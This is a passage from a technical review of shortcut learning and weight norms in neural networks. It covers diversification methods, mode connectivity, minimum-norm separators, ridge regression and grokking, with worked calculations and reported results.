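The second network can also disagree without learning shape. It can learn to recognise unlabelled examples and reverse its answer on them, which Pagliardini and colleagues expect when telling unlabelled examples from training examples is easier than learning the other feature. In one of their tasks, the result depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. The training images paired a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. The method reached 73.3% accuracy when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

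Lee and colleagues train several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. They train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data, rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head could disagree completely with another by reversing its answers while using the same features. On Waterbirds without exceptions, the better of two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks.

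Requiring the two rules to be independent is right when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled data, so that the rules agree about half the time. Requiring the rules to disagree completely is right when the features always conflict. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared the two methods on data with different mixtures and found that neither was best on all of them.

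Teney and colleagues use no unlabelled data. For each training image, they compute how the network's top score would change with small changes to the input, and they penalise pairs of networks whose scores respond to the same changes. When they trained 32 networks, they found at least one network that relied on each of the four blocks. The best accuracies were 95.6% for digits, 81.8% for house numbers, 69.2% for clothing and 61.1% for objects. The same architecture did better on all four when only one block was informative.

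Disagreement training is good at finding rules, but the networks it produces may have larger weight norms than those rules need. If the two solutions are heads on a single network, they also share most of their weights, so they don't have separate total norms. Training separate networks, as Pagliardini and colleagues do, is better for measuring norms.

### Choosing the weights

Another approach keeps the data and the loss the same but changes the starting weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training picture, blanked random pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to memorise the result. Starting from those weights, they then trained it on the correct labels with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, a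 ResNet18 network fitted all the training labels whether it started from these weights or from random ones, but its test accuracy was 56.0% from these weights and 84.8% from random ones.

Training from the bad start moved the weights by only about 21% of their final norm, compared with 95% from a random start. The final norm was also larger than after a random start, at least in the larger ResNet50 network, where Liu and colleagues show this. The poor solution may not need a large norm, because many of the weights may be left over from memorising labels that no longer matter. The method also gives little control over which poor solution appears. Someone who wants a particular shortcut can start from a network trained to use it and continue training it on the full training set.

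For small tasks, researchers can write the weights by hand. Lan and colleagues did this for an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights so that the memory counts up at each a and down at each b, which means the network's rule is known exactly. This network was correct for every length they tried, up to 1,500 of each letter. The best network they trained also fit the training strings, but by a different rule. It saw at most 21 of each letter in training and first failed at 73.

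A hand-written solution seldom has the smallest possible norm, though. Abudy and colleagues built a network by hand for nested addition formulas, with a squared norm of 54.7. A search that changed only its weights, looking for a shorter description, found a version with the same training and test loss and a squared norm of 34.1. The norm also depends heavily on the kinds of unit available. For the strings of a's and b's, two networks predicted essentially perfectly, but one had a squared norm of 15 and the other, restricted to units that gradient descent can train, had a squared norm of 719. Nobody knows how to write a classifier for photographs of cows by hand, so the method is limited to tasks with an explicit algorithm.

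### Checking which rule a network uses

With any method, the network may not have learned its assigned rule. Checking this requires inputs on which the two rules give different answers. Lubana and colleagues tested each network on four versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows the results expected from each pure rule, followed by their results for two fine-tuned networks. The last row uses their own method, which adds penalties for using the box. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class that the box points to.

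| Network | Box kept | Box removed | Box moved at random | Image replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the image (expected) | high | high | high | about 10% |
| Uses only the box (expected) | high | about 10% | about 10% | high |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.4% | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning with penalties | 71.5% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

Moving the box shows that a network trained by ordinary fine-tuning has learned both features and usually classifies by the box. Testing only on images without boxes would miss this, because the network does slightly better on them than the alternative. Since the network mixes the intended solution with the shortcut, its norm includes the weights needed for both rules. It should be grouped separately, or the comparison will be between a pure solution and a mixture.

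Weaker checks are available when nobody can edit the feature. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most affect an output, on a training image that paired a digit with a photograph. It showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, although both gave the same label. A few labels can also show which of two known candidates is better. In their experiments, a single labelled image on which the heads disagreed was sometimes enough.

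### Paths between the solutions

Two solutions are mode-connected if a continuous path through weight space joins them without the loss rising along the way. The simplest candidate is a straight line,

w(t) = (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B, with t running from 0 to 1.

A quadratic path bends towards a third point, which is optimised to keep the loss low along the path. Lubana and colleagues easily found low-loss quadratic paths between networks trained with the box and networks trained without it. The straight paths crossed a barrier of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units of one network to match those of the other. This reordering changes a network's weights but not its outputs.

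They conjecture that such a barrier always means that the two networks use different rules, and prove it for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Evidence from text classifiers supports the conjecture. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned many models on the same data and found that they fell into clusters, with low loss on straight lines within a cluster and barriers between clusters. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the models in one cluster behaved on unusual test sentences as if word order did not matter, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. Measuring loss along straight lines between models is therefore a way to sort many training runs into groups with little compute before testing a few from each.

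Connectivity also bears on whether weight decay can move training from one solution to the other. Suppose w_A has norm 10, w_B has norm 12, and the loss is constant along the straight line between them. On leaving w_B, the initial rate of change of ½‖w‖² is

w_B·(w_A − w_B) ≤ ‖w_B‖(‖w_A‖ − ‖w_B‖) = 12 × (10 − 12) = −24.

Along a straight path, the norm therefore starts to fall immediately, so w_B cannot be a minimum of the penalised loss. Along a curved path, the norm might first rise, for example to 15 halfway along, and weight decay would then push against the move even though it ends at a smaller norm. Lubana and colleagues found only curved paths between networks that used different rules, so anyone using paths to study weight decay should plot the norm along them as well as the loss. Even if both fall steadily along a path, training may not follow it.

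### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of two solutions would go as follows.

1. Use the same architecture, optimiser and starting weights for both, and apply weight decay to the same set of weights.
2. Construct each solution, then measure its loss on the original training data, without any term added to force it.
3. Repeat with many random seeds and many penalty strengths λ, using the same number of runs for each solution.
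4. Test every network on inputs where the rules disagree, and set aside those that mix the rules.
5. Correct for rescaling, and find the smallest norm in each group at each level of training loss.
6. Remove whatever forced the solution, continue training, and keep measuring the loss, the norm and the rule.

For fine-tuned models, the distance from the starting weights takes the place of the norm in step 5.

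The number of runs matters because the smallest of 100 norms will usually be lower than the smallest of 10, even if nothing else differs. The spread between runs matters too. If the lowest norm found is 10.0 for the intended solution and 9.8 for the shortcut, and repeated runs of either vary by 1, the results don't show which solution can reach the lower norm. The comparison also needs several values of λ because the answer can change with the loss. A shortcut that has barely memorised its exceptions may have a low norm at a moderate loss but need a high one at a very low loss, where the network has to be confident about the exceptions as well.

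### When the forcing itself raises the norm

The main confound in these comparisons is that the method used to force a solution can itself raise the weight norm. Only some of the weight settings that follow the intended rule at a given training loss also satisfy the forcing constraint, so the constraint can raise the smallest possible norm but can't lower it. If ordinary training gives a shortcut with norm 10 and a forced intended solution has norm 12, the gap of 2 could come from the rule, the constraint, or both. The problem is worst when researchers force only one solution, which is also the easiest experiment to run because ordinary training produces the other.

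One control is to force both solutions in the same way. If the intended solution comes from data with random backgrounds, the shortcut should come from data with random animals, even though ordinary training would have produced a shortcut. For a penalty on behaviour outside the domain, the equivalent is a sham constraint, which penalises a new network for departing from the unforced solution's recorded outputs outside the domain. This requires the same precision on the same inputs as the real penalty, but doesn't require different behaviour. If the norm rises from 10 to 11.5 under the sham constraint, most of the original gap probably came from the forcing.

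Another control is to construct the same solution in several ways. If any of them produces an intended solution with norm 11, the rule does not need a norm of 12. Weakening the constraint step by step also helps, because the weakest setting at which the network still passes the disagreement tests should add the least unnecessary norm. Methods that act directly on the weights need extra care. For example, the penalties in Lubana and colleagues' method push the weights across a barrier from the old solution, and the resulting norm may reflect that push as much as the rule.

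The last step of the protocol, continuing training without the constraint, tests for the confound. If the norm falls from 12 to 10 at the same loss and the network still passes its tests, the extra norm came from the constraint. The loss has to be tracked throughout, because the norm can also fall when the network fits the data less well. When Abudy and colleagues continued training a correct network for balanced brackets with a squared-norm penalty, its squared norm fell from 104.6 to 100.9, but the code length of the training strings rose from 1,544 to 1,563 bits.

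A network may switch to the other rule for reasons other than its smaller norm. From Liu and colleagues' bad start, adding weight decay (a squared-norm penalty) raised test accuracy from 56.0% to 83.2%. Momentum alone, which carries part of each step over into the next and does not penalise the weights, raised it to 89.0%. The improvement with weight decay therefore does not by itself show that the network left its first solution because of that solution's large norm. To attribute a switch to the norm, the experiment must also show that the network does not switch when trained without weight decay.

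A network that stays at its starting solution may simply be stuck. Once the loss on every training example is essentially zero, the gradient and the noise from random batches both vanish, so plain SGD stops moving whatever the quality of the solution. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from weights with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Adding random noise to the labels kept training moving, and the network escaped and came within one percentage point of the test accuracy that SGD reached from a random start. Step size can matter as well. In Lubana and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with small and medium steps usually left the network dependent on the box, whereas large steps removed the dependence. The continued training should therefore start from each of the two solutions and use several step sizes. The evidence that regularisation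 favours one solution is much stronger if the network switches in only one direction, and only with weight decay on.

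## When does the solution with the smallest norm use the shortcut?

Linear classifiers avoid many of these difficulties, and Sagawa and colleagues used them to explain why a minimum-norm separator might use a shortcut. In their model, each solution has to memorise the training examples that are exceptions to the feature it relies on, so the solution with fewer exceptions tends to have the smaller norm.

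### Why each memorised example adds norm

Each training example in the model has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input with three parts. The intended feature is a single number equal to y plus random noise. The shortcut feature is another number, equal to y plus noise on most examples and to −y plus noise on the exceptions. The remaining N numbers are noise unrelated to the label. They represent details peculiar to one picture, such as the arrangement of leaves behind a bird.

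The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its margin on an example is y times this total. A separator is a weight vector with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose that they are exactly at right angles and that each has squared length ℓ². Adding βy times one example's noise vector to the weights raises the margin on that example by βℓ² and leaves all the other margins unchanged. It also adds β²ℓ² to the squared norm. Gaining a margin of m on one example in this way therefore costs

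m²/ℓ²,

and the costs for different examples add up.

Fitting an exception requires especially large noise weights. If a feature has weight 1, it contributes a margin of +1 on ordinary examples and −1 on its exceptions. The noise weights must then supply a margin of 2 on each exception, which adds 4/ℓ² to the squared norm.

### A calculation with 1,000 examples

Take 1,000 examples with ℓ² = 100, and let each feature be exactly +1 or −1. Suppose that a feature points to the wrong label on a share q of the examples and has weight u. The noise weights must supply a margin of 1 − u on each ordinary example and 1 + u on each exception, so the squared norm is

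u² + 10(1 − q)(1 − u)² + 10q(1 + u)² = 11u² − 20(1 − 2q)u + 10.

This is smallest at u = 10(1 − 2q)/11, where it equals

10 − 100(1 − 2q)²/11.

Memorising all 1,000 examples without using any feature gives a squared norm of 10. Using a shortcut that is wrong on 50 examples reduces this to 2.64, while using an intended feature that is wrong on 200 reduces it only to 6.73, so the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. If the intended feature is wrong on only 20 examples, the squared norm of its solution is 1.62, which is smaller than the shortcut's.

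A classifier can also use both features. This never requires a larger norm than using one, since the other weight can be set to zero, and it often allows a smaller norm. The table assumes that the two features' errors are independent.

| Exceptions to shortcut | Exceptions to intended feature | Shortcut alone | Intended feature alone | Both together | Shortcut's weight | Intended feature's weight |
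|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 2.64 | 6.73 | 2.34 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The minimum-norm separator gives some weight to both features in both rows. The noise in a new picture is at right angles to the noise in the training set, so the memorised part of the weights has no effect on how the picture is classified. When the two features disagree, the classifier therefore follows the one with the larger weight, which is the shortcut in the first row and the intended feature in the second.

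More data of the same kind does not help the intended feature. With 2,000 examples and the same error rates as in the first row, the solution has a norm of 4.57 if it uses only the shortcut and 13.14 if it uses only the intended feature, so the gap roughly doubles. In the modular arithmetic of Varma and colleagues, by contrast, more data favours the general rule, because that rule has no exceptions.

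### The general result

Sagawa and colleagues prove two bounds that do not require the features to be exactly ±1. Let n be the number of training examples, n_exc the number of exceptions to the shortcut, and σ² the typical squared length of a noise vector.

Proposition 1 states that some separator that ignores the intended feature has

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂n_exc/σ²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The separator in their proof has a shortcut weight of about 1.31 and spends about 6.8/σ² on memorising each exception.

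Proposition 2 states that every separator that ignores the shortcut has

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃n/σ²,

for another constant γ₃. The random noise in the intended feature leaves a fixed fraction of all the examples without enough margin, so the classifier has to memorise them. The first bound grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the size of the whole training set. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut separator must have the smaller norm.

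The two propositions leave out classifiers that use both features. Theorem 1 covers every separator, under these conditions:

- the shortcut agrees with the label on at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and there are at least 100 exceptions;
- the noise in the intended feature has a variance of at least 1;
- the noise in the shortcut has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100n_ord)), where n_ord is the number of ordinary examples;
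- σ² is at most n_ord/600².

Under these conditions, if N is large enough, the minimum-norm separator very probably has a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Worst-group error is the highest error rate among four groups of test examples, sorted by label and shortcut. In a version of the model with unlimited data, a noiseless shortcut and no noise features to memorise with, a classifier trained to give each group equal importance has a worst-group error below 1/4.

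These conditions are extreme. They require at least 200,000 examples, an intended feature that has the wrong sign on at least 16% of them, and a shortcut that disagrees with the label on at most 0.05%. The worked example shows that the shortcut can have the smaller norm under much milder conditions, so the theorem's numbers probably reflect the proof more than the point where the effect begins.

Simulations support this. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes on 3,000 synthetic examples, of which 10% were exceptions to the shortcut. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a classifier too small to fit all the training data. For large classifiers, this error levelled off at around 55%. Increasing the size did no harm when the exceptions made up half the data, or when the shortcut was noisier than the intended feature.

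### Large and small image classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues developed the simulations and the theory to explain an effect of model size that they had already found on real photographs. They had used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, the task was to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, so gender is a shortcut and blond men are the main exceptions. For both datasets, they reweighted the training loss so that each combination of label and shortcut counted equally, however few pictures it had.

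On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks fitted every training picture and their average error fell, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training pictures did better than 42.4%.

Reweighting fails in the large models because a minimum-norm separator must classify every training example with a margin of 1, however heavily each example is weighted. Removing an example lifts this requirement for that example. Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small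 network trained on all the data.

The same happens in the worked example. If we keep all 50 exceptions but only 50 ordinary examples, the shortcut is right half the time, so it is useless. A solution that memorises all 100 examples has a norm of 1.00, while one that uses an intended feature that is wrong on 20 of them has a norm of 0.82.

These experiments measured error rates, so they support the explanation but don't test its claim about norms. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) adds some evidence that networks memorise the exceptions. It identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on the exceptions in the training set but hardly affect accuracy on other examples.

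Larger networks do not always rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group errors at every size when they trained without reweighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested unweighted training more widely, with several image and language architectures, and found that extra size never increased worst-group error. It reduced the error for some networks pre-trained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. This may be because better pre-trained features leave fewer birds for the network to memorise.

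### When the intended feature is always right

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the minimum-norm separator can fail to follow the intended feature, even when that feature has no exceptions, if the shortcut has a large scale, meaning that its numerical values are large.

In the example with 1,000 examples, the intended feature might always be right and the shortcut wrong on 10 of them. If both features are ±1, the solution that uses only the intended feature of the two has a squared norm of 0.91, and the solution that uses only the shortcut has a squared norm of 1.27. If the shortcut is then multiplied by 10, so that its values are ±10, it can provide the same margin with a tenth of the weight, and therefore a hundredth of the squared norm. The shortcut solution's total squared norm falls to 0.41,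 nearly all of it from memorising the 10 exceptions.

The best separator that uses both features has a squared norm of 0.29. The shortcut contributes 0.70 to its margin on ordinary examples and the intended feature contributes 0.29, so the classifier follows the shortcut on new examples where the two features disagree. With 50 exceptions instead of 10, no scale would be large enough to make the classifier follow the shortcut, because memorising the exceptions would add too much to the norm.

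Puli and colleagues prove a general version for n examples and k exceptions to the shortcut, with k below n/10. The inputs contain d numbers, most of them noise, and the shortcut takes the values ±B. If d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and B is larger than a constant times √(d/k), the minimum-norm separator very probably relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. The condition on d makes the noise vectors long enough for the classifier to memorise the exceptions with small weights, and the condition on B lets it use the shortcut with a small weight. The result can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

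They also trained such a classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input values and B = 10. The shortcut was right about 90% of the time. The classifier fitted all the training examples. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut was right, but only about 30% of the time when the shortcut was wrong.

### Loss functions that discourage uneven margins

Cross-entropy always falls a little when a margin grows, and the minimum-norm separator requires only that every margin be at least 1. A classifier can therefore have large margins on the ordinary examples and small ones on the exceptions. If the intended feature is always right, it gives the same margin on every example, so Puli and colleagues designed losses that favour equal margins.

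One of them adds a penalty on the size of the output:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²,

where m is the margin on an example. With λ = 0.1 this is smallest at a margin of about 1.2, so training gains nothing by going further. Another loss multiplies m by a factor that shrinks as m grows, and then applies cross-entropy to the product. The product reaches its maximum at m ≈ 1.28T, where T is a setting chosen by the designer, and larger margins increase the loss.

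Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear task with more examples than input values, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the intended feature. The shortcut's contribution changes sign on the exceptions, and the noise affects every example differently, so neither can contribute to a constant margin. The result no longer holds when there are more input values than examples, because the noise weights can then even out the margins.

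The guarantee does not cover large networks, but the margin-control losses still helped. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for ordinary training and for the four such losses that Puli and colleagues tried. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of particular demographic groups are a shortcut for recognising toxic comments.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Margin-control losses |
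|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The researchers chose the training settings using validation data that identified the shortcut. Without that data, the new losses still reached 70.3–76.7% on CelebA, compared with 57.5% for cross-entropy. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the new losses also did better on the other two datasets.

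Uneven margins are not the only cause of shortcut use, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters. Suppose that the clusters' centres are at right angles and each has length 1. The weight that the network gives to the direction of a cluster is then, apart from its sign,

π/(v + π),

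where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. If v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. Shortcut examples usually form the large clusters, so their directions dominate. If v is close to zero, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance disappears. No norm penalty enters this calculation. Lim and colleagues also prove that the preference can survive a penalty on large outputs like the one above.

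### Geometric skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies another way a shortcut can lower the norm even though the intended feature is always right. It begins with a case where the shortcut does not lower the norm. Suppose the intended feature equals the label, the shortcut is ±1, and there are no noise features. With weight v on the intended feature and u on the shortcut, an ordinary example requires v + u ≥ 1 and an exception requires v − u ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives v ≥ 1, so the norm is smallest when v = 1 and u = 0, and the classifier ignores the shortcut however rare the exceptions are.

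Real intended features are more complicated than a single number. Nagarajan and colleagues passed pictures of handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units, so that a linear classifier could separate them perfectly by shape. The minimum norm needed to separate them grew with the number of training pictures. The researchers do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult pictures.

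Suppose each picture also has a colour that usually matches its label. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that separates all the pictures by shape, and w_exc the smallest one that separates only the exceptions to the colour rule. Because there are few exceptions, w_exc has a smaller norm than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, a classifier can have a smaller norm if it uses colour for most of the pictures and shape for the exceptions.

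Let r be the ratio ‖w_exc‖/‖w_all‖, and let the colour feature be ±1. The colour weight u in the minimum-norm separator then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ u ≤ 1/r − 1.

At r = 0.04 the colour weight is at least 0.6. If r is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero and the classifier can hardly use colour. The lower bound is positive only when r is below 1/4, so for moderate skews the theorem does not show whether the classifier uses the shortcut.

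Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in deep networks. They added a line to CIFAR-10 pictures, and its colour usually matched the class in training. Changing this relation at test time lowered the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, by at least 10 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the network needing a larger norm to fit more of CIFAR-10, although their theorem covers only linear classifiers.

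Training can also produce a model that uses a shortcut even when the minimum-norm separator does not. In the case with no noise features, gradient descent gives the shortcut some weight early on, because most examples support it. The shortcut's share of the output then shrinks at the slow 1/log t rate that Soudry and colleagues found, and more slowly when exceptions are rarer. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To isolate it, they made a training set in which colour and label were unrelated, then duplicated the pictures in which the two matched until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the minimum-norm separator, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

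### How the strength of the penalty matters

A minimum-norm separator is the solution that training approaches as the penalty vanishes. With a larger penalty, the classifier can fit the training data less closely, and its use of the shortcut may rise or fall. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses how the penalty affects shortcut use in ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus λ‖w‖².

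The simplest case has unlimited data and two features with variance 1 and correlation α. The label depends only on the intended feature, with a true weight of 1. Solving for the minimum gives

shortcut weight = αλ/((1 + λ)² − α²),

intended weight = (1 + λ − α²)/((1 + λ)² − α²).

For α = 0.8 the results are:

| λ | Shortcut weight | Intended weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
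| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty, the model gives the shortcut no weight. The penalty on squared weights is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one, so the shortcut's weight rises at first as the penalty strength λ increases. It falls again at large λ, but only because the penalty shrinks every weight. The shortcut's weight keeps rising relative to the intended feature's.

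Bombari and Mondelli prove that the same rise and fall occurs with many features and limited data. They also show that, with enough data, the λ that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where shortcut use is still rising. Tuning λ for ordinary test accuracy will therefore produce a model that relies partly on the shortcut. Setting λ to zero may not prevent this in a large model, because linear regression on very many random nonlinear features behaves like ordinary ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when its own λ is zero.

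Results for classifiers depend on the rest of the training setup. In a version of their linear task with 800 input values, Puli and colleagues found that a very small penalty raised accuracy to about 50% on data with the shortcut reversed. Larger penalties made accuracy worse than no penalty did, probably because the large-scale shortcut reduces the loss most for a given norm. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models, but only when combined with reweighting. A strong penalty stops a model from memorising the exceptions, and reweighting makes errors on them add more to the loss, so the intended feature becomes the better choice. Without reweighting, the model can misclassify the exceptions with little increase in loss.

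### When the intended rule is harder to compute

All the linear models above can read the intended feature directly from the input. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out an important possibility, that an accurate intended rule needs a larger norm because it is more complex.

For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1. The intended rule gives +1 when x₁ and x₂ are equal and −1 when they differ, which is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The shortcut is to use x₃, which matches the label in training. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the shortcut needs one hidden unit for each value of x₃, and its smallest squared norm at a margin of 1 is 4. The XOR rule needs one for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, and its smallest squared norm is 4√2, or about 5.66. The shortcut therefore has the smaller norm even though neither rule has any exceptions.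 If x₃ did have exceptions, memorising them would have to add more than about 1.66 to the shortcut's squared norm before the pure intended solution had the smaller norm.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies how such a network trains when the intended rule is XOR and the shortcut is linear. It proves that the shortcut always comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The shortcut also eventually suppresses the intended feature. The result describes the course of training, so it does not establish that the smaller norm causes the shortcut to dominate.

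A feature can also gain an early lead for reasons unrelated to the norm of the final solution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this in a simplified model where each feature has a fixed signal strength. If the shortcut agrees with the label on a share α of the examples, its margin initially grows faster than the intended feature's exactly when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the intended feature's strength. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger. It can then lead early in training even if fitting its exceptions eventually gives the shortcut solution the larger norm.

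## When does a general rule cost less norm than memorising?

A network can memorise a few exceptions or its whole training set. Researchers have compared the norm needed to memorise the whole set with the norm of a general rule, mostly by studying grokking, in which a network fits its training set and only much later begins to generalise. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2021 on small arithmetic tasks. A standard task is addition modulo 113, where the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest.

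The delay between fitting the training data and generalising can be long. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) trained 29 small transformers on addition modulo 97. All fitted their training pairs within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the test pairs.

### Two circuits and three conditions

Varma and colleagues explain the delay by a competition between two kinds of circuit, meaning mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into outputs. A memorising circuit stores the answers to the training pairs. A generalising circuit computes the sum. The one that transformers learn works roughly like a clock face with 113 hours: it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It then gives each candidate answer c a score of

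Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Every cosine is 1 for the right answer, and some are usually well below 1 for a wrong one.

Both circuits can fit the training set. The more efficient one produces a larger score, or logit, for the correct answer from the same norm, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking:

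1. The generalising circuit works on new pairs and the memorising circuit does not.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. Training learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation. They wrote both circuits as fixed lookup tables and trained only the strength of each. When the generalising table had a norm of 1 and learned more slowly than the memorising table, which had a norm of 2, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When they raised the generalising norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient to produce this delay, but because they chose the norms themselves, it is no evidence about the norms of real networks.

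Experiments on real networks support the condition about speed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits curves to the times that networks of different sizes take to memorise and to generalise, and uses the point where the curves cross to predict the size at which generalisation becomes consistently delayed. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) made memorising harder by representing each number as a short binary code instead of giving it its own input, and training and test accuracy then rose together.

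### How weight decay divides the norm

Suppose that both circuits produce the same logits on the training set, and that the network adds their outputs with strengths s_g (generalising) and s_m (memorising). The training loss then depends only on the total, s_g + s_m, and weight decay settles the split. If P_g and P_m are the norms that the circuits need at strength 1, Varma and colleagues model the squared norm as

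s_g^(2/κ) P_g² + s_m^(2/κ) P_m²,

where κ is the number of layers in a simple ReLU network.

Varma and colleagues prove that the best split of strength between circuits takes one of two forms. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets all the strength, because strengthening an already strong circuit adds no more norm than strengthening a weak one. If κ is below 2, the first bit of strength adds almost no norm, so every circuit gets some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With P_g = 1 and P_m = 2, the generalising circuit gets 80% of the strength at κ = 1 and 89% at κ = 1.2. Linear classifiers correspond to κ = 1, which fits with the earlier examples in which the minimum-norm separator used both features. The proof treats the circuits as having separate weights, and they leave open which form applies to transformers.

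The result describes the optimum, while *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) studies how training moves towards a smaller norm once the network fits its data. For squared error, in the limit of tiny steps and tiny weight decay, training stays close to zero loss and moves in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reaches a similar result for regression, but does not cover classification, where the weights keep growing.

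Musat illustrates the idea with a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1) and quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the example but does not compute addition. Weight decay then moves them slowly to about (1, 1). The squared norm falls from 4 to 2, and the model can now add any two numbers.

Minimising the norm gives the general rule here only because the two inputs in the example are equal. If the training example were 2 + 1 = 3, the smallest weights that fit it would be (1.2, 0.6), and the model would answer 1.8 for 1 + 1. The result depends on the data, so whether it also holds in modular arithmetic has to be measured or proved.

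### Measuring the two solutions

Varma and colleagues measured the norms of one-layer transformers that each contained only one of the two circuits. To get memorising networks, they trained on random labels, which no rule fits, so they could attribute the whole norm to memorising. To get generalising networks, they trained on large sets of correctly labelled pairs and then checked whether the logits matched the clock algorithm, which can build its logits only from 56 basic patterns, one for each frequency. They accepted a network if these patterns accounted for more than 95% of the size of its logits across all pairs and answers.

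They repeated this with different random seeds, strengths of weight decay and dataset sizes, and compared networks whose correct logits were about equal. At a given logit, the weight norm rose with the number of training examples in memorising networks but stayed flat in generalising ones.

This is the clearest template so far for comparing the norms of two solutions, because it uses the same architecture for both, matches their outputs and checks which rule the generalising networks follow. But the random labels introduce a bias. Since a + b = b + a, a network that memorises true sums can store one answer for both orders, as Varma and colleagues mention. Independent random labels rule this out, so the measured norms may be higher than memorising the true labels requires. Matching on the correct logit is also imperfect, because the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

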